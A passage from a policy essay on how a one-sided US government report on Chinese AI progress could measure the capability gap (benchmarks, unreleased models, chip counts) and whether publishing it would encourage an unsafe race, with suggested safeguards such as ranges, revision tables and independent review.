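Tests are the most accurate of these indicators, and CAISI's recent results put Chinese models months behind American ones. But the size of the gap depends on who picks the tests. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. A report could honestly put China ahead, level or behind, depending on which of these models and benchmarks it included.

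Scores also go out of date within weeks. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily put the gap at 3% in October, possibly using a different measure, and in November Ahmed warned of a possible nine-month lag. The most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks changed twice between June and September.

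Fortunately, tests are also cheap to repeat. A government could update the scores every month and leave the yearly report to explain them.

### The best internal model

The most important thing to estimate is the ability of China's best model, whether or not anyone outside has seen it. It is also the hardest, because CAISI can compare only the Chinese models that companies release. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, says the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than it looks.

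*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says systems already in use are fairly easy to judge, and suggests using spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews for secret projects. An analyst without such sources could start from the best released model and add a guess for how long developers wait before releasing models. If Chinese companies release a model a month after finishing it and American companies wait four months, the true American lead is about three months longer than the public one. If China has a secret state project, the guess could be wrong by much more than that, and nobody would find out until much later.

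A report could give a low-confidence judgement on this, but not a measurement. The judgement would remain valid for a few months at most.

### Speed and secrecy

A yearly report is slow for a field in which the gap it measures is shorter than a year. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models AI as a part of national power, warns that its own figures will probably be out of date on publication. This is a problem for test scores and chip stocks, but mostly not for chip factories, chipmaking machines and power stations, which take years to build. It would be sensible to update the fast-changing figures more often than the slow-changing ones. Congress has already funded part of this work. Its fiscal 2026 spending act gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million to test Chinese models and estimate the gap, as Dang reported.

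Publishing detail can also do damage. If a report listed the smuggling routes officials had found, smugglers would switch to others. A precise figure for one company could expose a source. Publishing only national totals, some months late, would avoid much of this but make the figures harder to check. The risk that Beijing would learn about its own weaknesses from a report seems less serious, since Huawei presumably knows which machines it can't buy.

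A hostile report could also make Chinese companies publish less. Moonshot, for example, can stop releasing model weights whenever it likes. The Pentagon's report faces much less of this risk because very little of its evidence is information the PLA chooses to release, and the PLA can't hide a shipyard from satellites.

### Whether a report would speed up a race

Several writers worry that governments will accept more danger if they think they are in a race. An exaggerated view of a rival's progress has had this effect before. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concludes from this that a government needs better intelligence on Chinese AI, and argues that Western observers have tended to overestimate China's progress.

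But accurate information can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful technology. Each has some capability, x, and chooses how much safety, s, to buy with it, which leaves x − s for performance, k. The chance that state i beats state j is

P(i wins) = e<sup>m·k<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>m·k<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>m·k<sub>j</sub></sup>)

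where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2 in performance, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. The winner then uses the technology, and the less safety it bought, the likelier a disaster that hurts both.

When both states' capabilities become public, the states may find that they are far apart, so they compete less and can take more safety precautions. Or they may find that they are close, and cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge makes the race safer on the whole than private knowledge does, except when small leads are very decisive.

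The United States and China seem to be close in AI, so by this model a report would be risky if a lead of a few months mattered a great deal. People disagree about whether it does. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage, and thinks that a strategy built on an incomplete picture could do more harm than the threat it is meant to counter. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of months means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If that is right, publishing the gap should do little harm. The model also assumes that both states learn the truth about each other, whereas a one-sided report gives one government's view, which may be mistaken.

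There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that players chose the unsafe option more often if they had fallen behind or if their opponent had just chosen it.

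The paper's title overstates the result. In the fullest statistical model, the effect of race position is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant without an adjustment for each player's first move (p = 0.113). The evidence for an effect of the opponent's last move is much stronger (p = 0.002). The players were also volunteers playing for small sums, not governments. But if the pattern holds, telling Americans that China is cutting corners on safety could do more harm than telling them that China is catching up.

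*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race, and that racing may convince them they have to race too. But Mike Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told The Washington Times (2025) that fears of escalating tensions are misplaced and that America needs to be constantly racing. He would take evidence that China was close as a reason to spend more, and presumably wouldn't want to slow down if China turned out to be far behind.

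A narrow lead already serves as an argument against safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office, and that the White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". This happened without a yearly report on Chinese AI. Since people will argue from newspaper figures of 3% or nine months anyway, an official estimate with an honest range would probably encourage racing less than its critics fear. Omitting the range could easily make the estimate encourage racing more, because an official number carries more weight than a newspaper's.

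### Who gains from the result

American AI companies have a larger stake in a one-sided report on AI than arms manufacturers have in the Pentagon's, because they also supply some of the evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee consulted American AI developers for its November report, and the first heading in the recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". The findings may be sound, but the developers would benefit from them even if they were wrong.

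But the companies don't all benefit from the same conclusion. An American company that sells models gains if Chinese models look dangerous and dependent on theft. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, gains if Huawei looks able to supply the country on its own, since blocking Nvidia's sales would then achieve little. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that the Chinese military doesn't use the company's chips, while researchers point to PLA contracts that mention them, according to Kakutani. Officials would be better protected if they heard both sides and the report disclosed which companies had advised them.

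### Arrangements that are less one-sided

Other ways of reporting on AI would cure some of these faults, but most need more cooperation.

| Arrangement | Faults it would cure | What it would still miss | Cooperation it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocal declarations | Guesswork about chips and data centres; no right of correction | Undeclared models | Both governments, and inspectors whom both accept |
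| Independent register | The publisher's interest in the result; hidden methods; yearly publication | Secret chips and models | Companies that disclose sales; no government has to agree |
| Joint testing | Disputes over scores; possibly the lack of access to unreleased models | Military use and the number of copies | Developers who share their models, and agreement on the tests |

Reciprocal declarations would fix the most problems but are the hardest to get. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for leading is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. The two sides would therefore need a decent estimate of the gap before negotiating, and a one-sided report might supply it. American lawmakers haven't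 ruled out an agreement. According to Dang, a draft spending bill from the House Appropriations Committee would fund work on "verification approaches for potential international agreements".

An independent register of chips already exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a public database that estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Epoch can publish its methods in full because it has no secret sources to protect, but the lack of such sources also makes the database weakest on smuggling and secret projects. A government report and a register would complement each other, as long as neither copied from the other without attribution.

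The American and British institutes already test Chinese models together. This helps with disputes over method, but the results still reflect only one side's view. Joint testing with China looks a long way off. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, sees as a rival to the two institutes.

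### Features that would answer specific faults

If Congress requires a one-sided report, it could avoid much of the trouble by specifying how the report should present its numbers. Congress could do this without Beijing's help.

Each estimate should include a range, the parts that produced it, the method for combining them, and the assumption that matters most. ChinaTalk's readers can see that remote use is the most important assumption in its estimate of China's total chips, so they know where better data would help.

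Each figure should also have its own date. A single cut-off date like ODNI's isn't enough, because a report on AI might combine a test from last month with a chip count from last year.

A revision table would list the old and new estimates of each quantity and the reason for the change. Epoch AI does something similar when it compares its smuggling figures with other estimates. For 2024, it estimates 169,000 smuggled chips, 24% more than CNAS's 136,000. The difference is 54% in H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI explains that it assumed a larger share of newer, faster chips. The Pentagon could have explained its lower estimate of China's military spending in a few similar lines.

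The authors should score their own forecasts, which neither version of the China AI Power Report Act would require. If their 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine outcomes in ten should fall inside them. A handful of forecasts a year is too few to test that properly, so the authors would need to make more.

A report should apply the same measures to the United States. Both bills call for American figures where applicable, but the government may not have them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading American developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time, so outsiders have to estimate the others' capacity much as they do for Chinese companies. Using the same measures for both countries would also make it easier to see when a measure was chosen because it suits a conclusion. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that without chip exports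 or smuggling, the United States would have 21 or 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. The two figures differ only in the number format used to rate Nvidia's newest chips, and a report should print both.

CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. That makes sense, because an attacker doesn't need the best model. Absolute measures would also give people who want to talk about a race less evidence to cite.

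Finally, outsiders should review the report before publication. The U.S. Senate bill says that the departments "may consult" private companies, laboratories, universities and "relevant media outlets", but it doesn't require anyone independent to check the result. Congress could require that a small panel with security clearances see the secret evidence and publish its objections in the report. To avoid repeating the Team B episode, the panel should be made up of people who already disagree about China.
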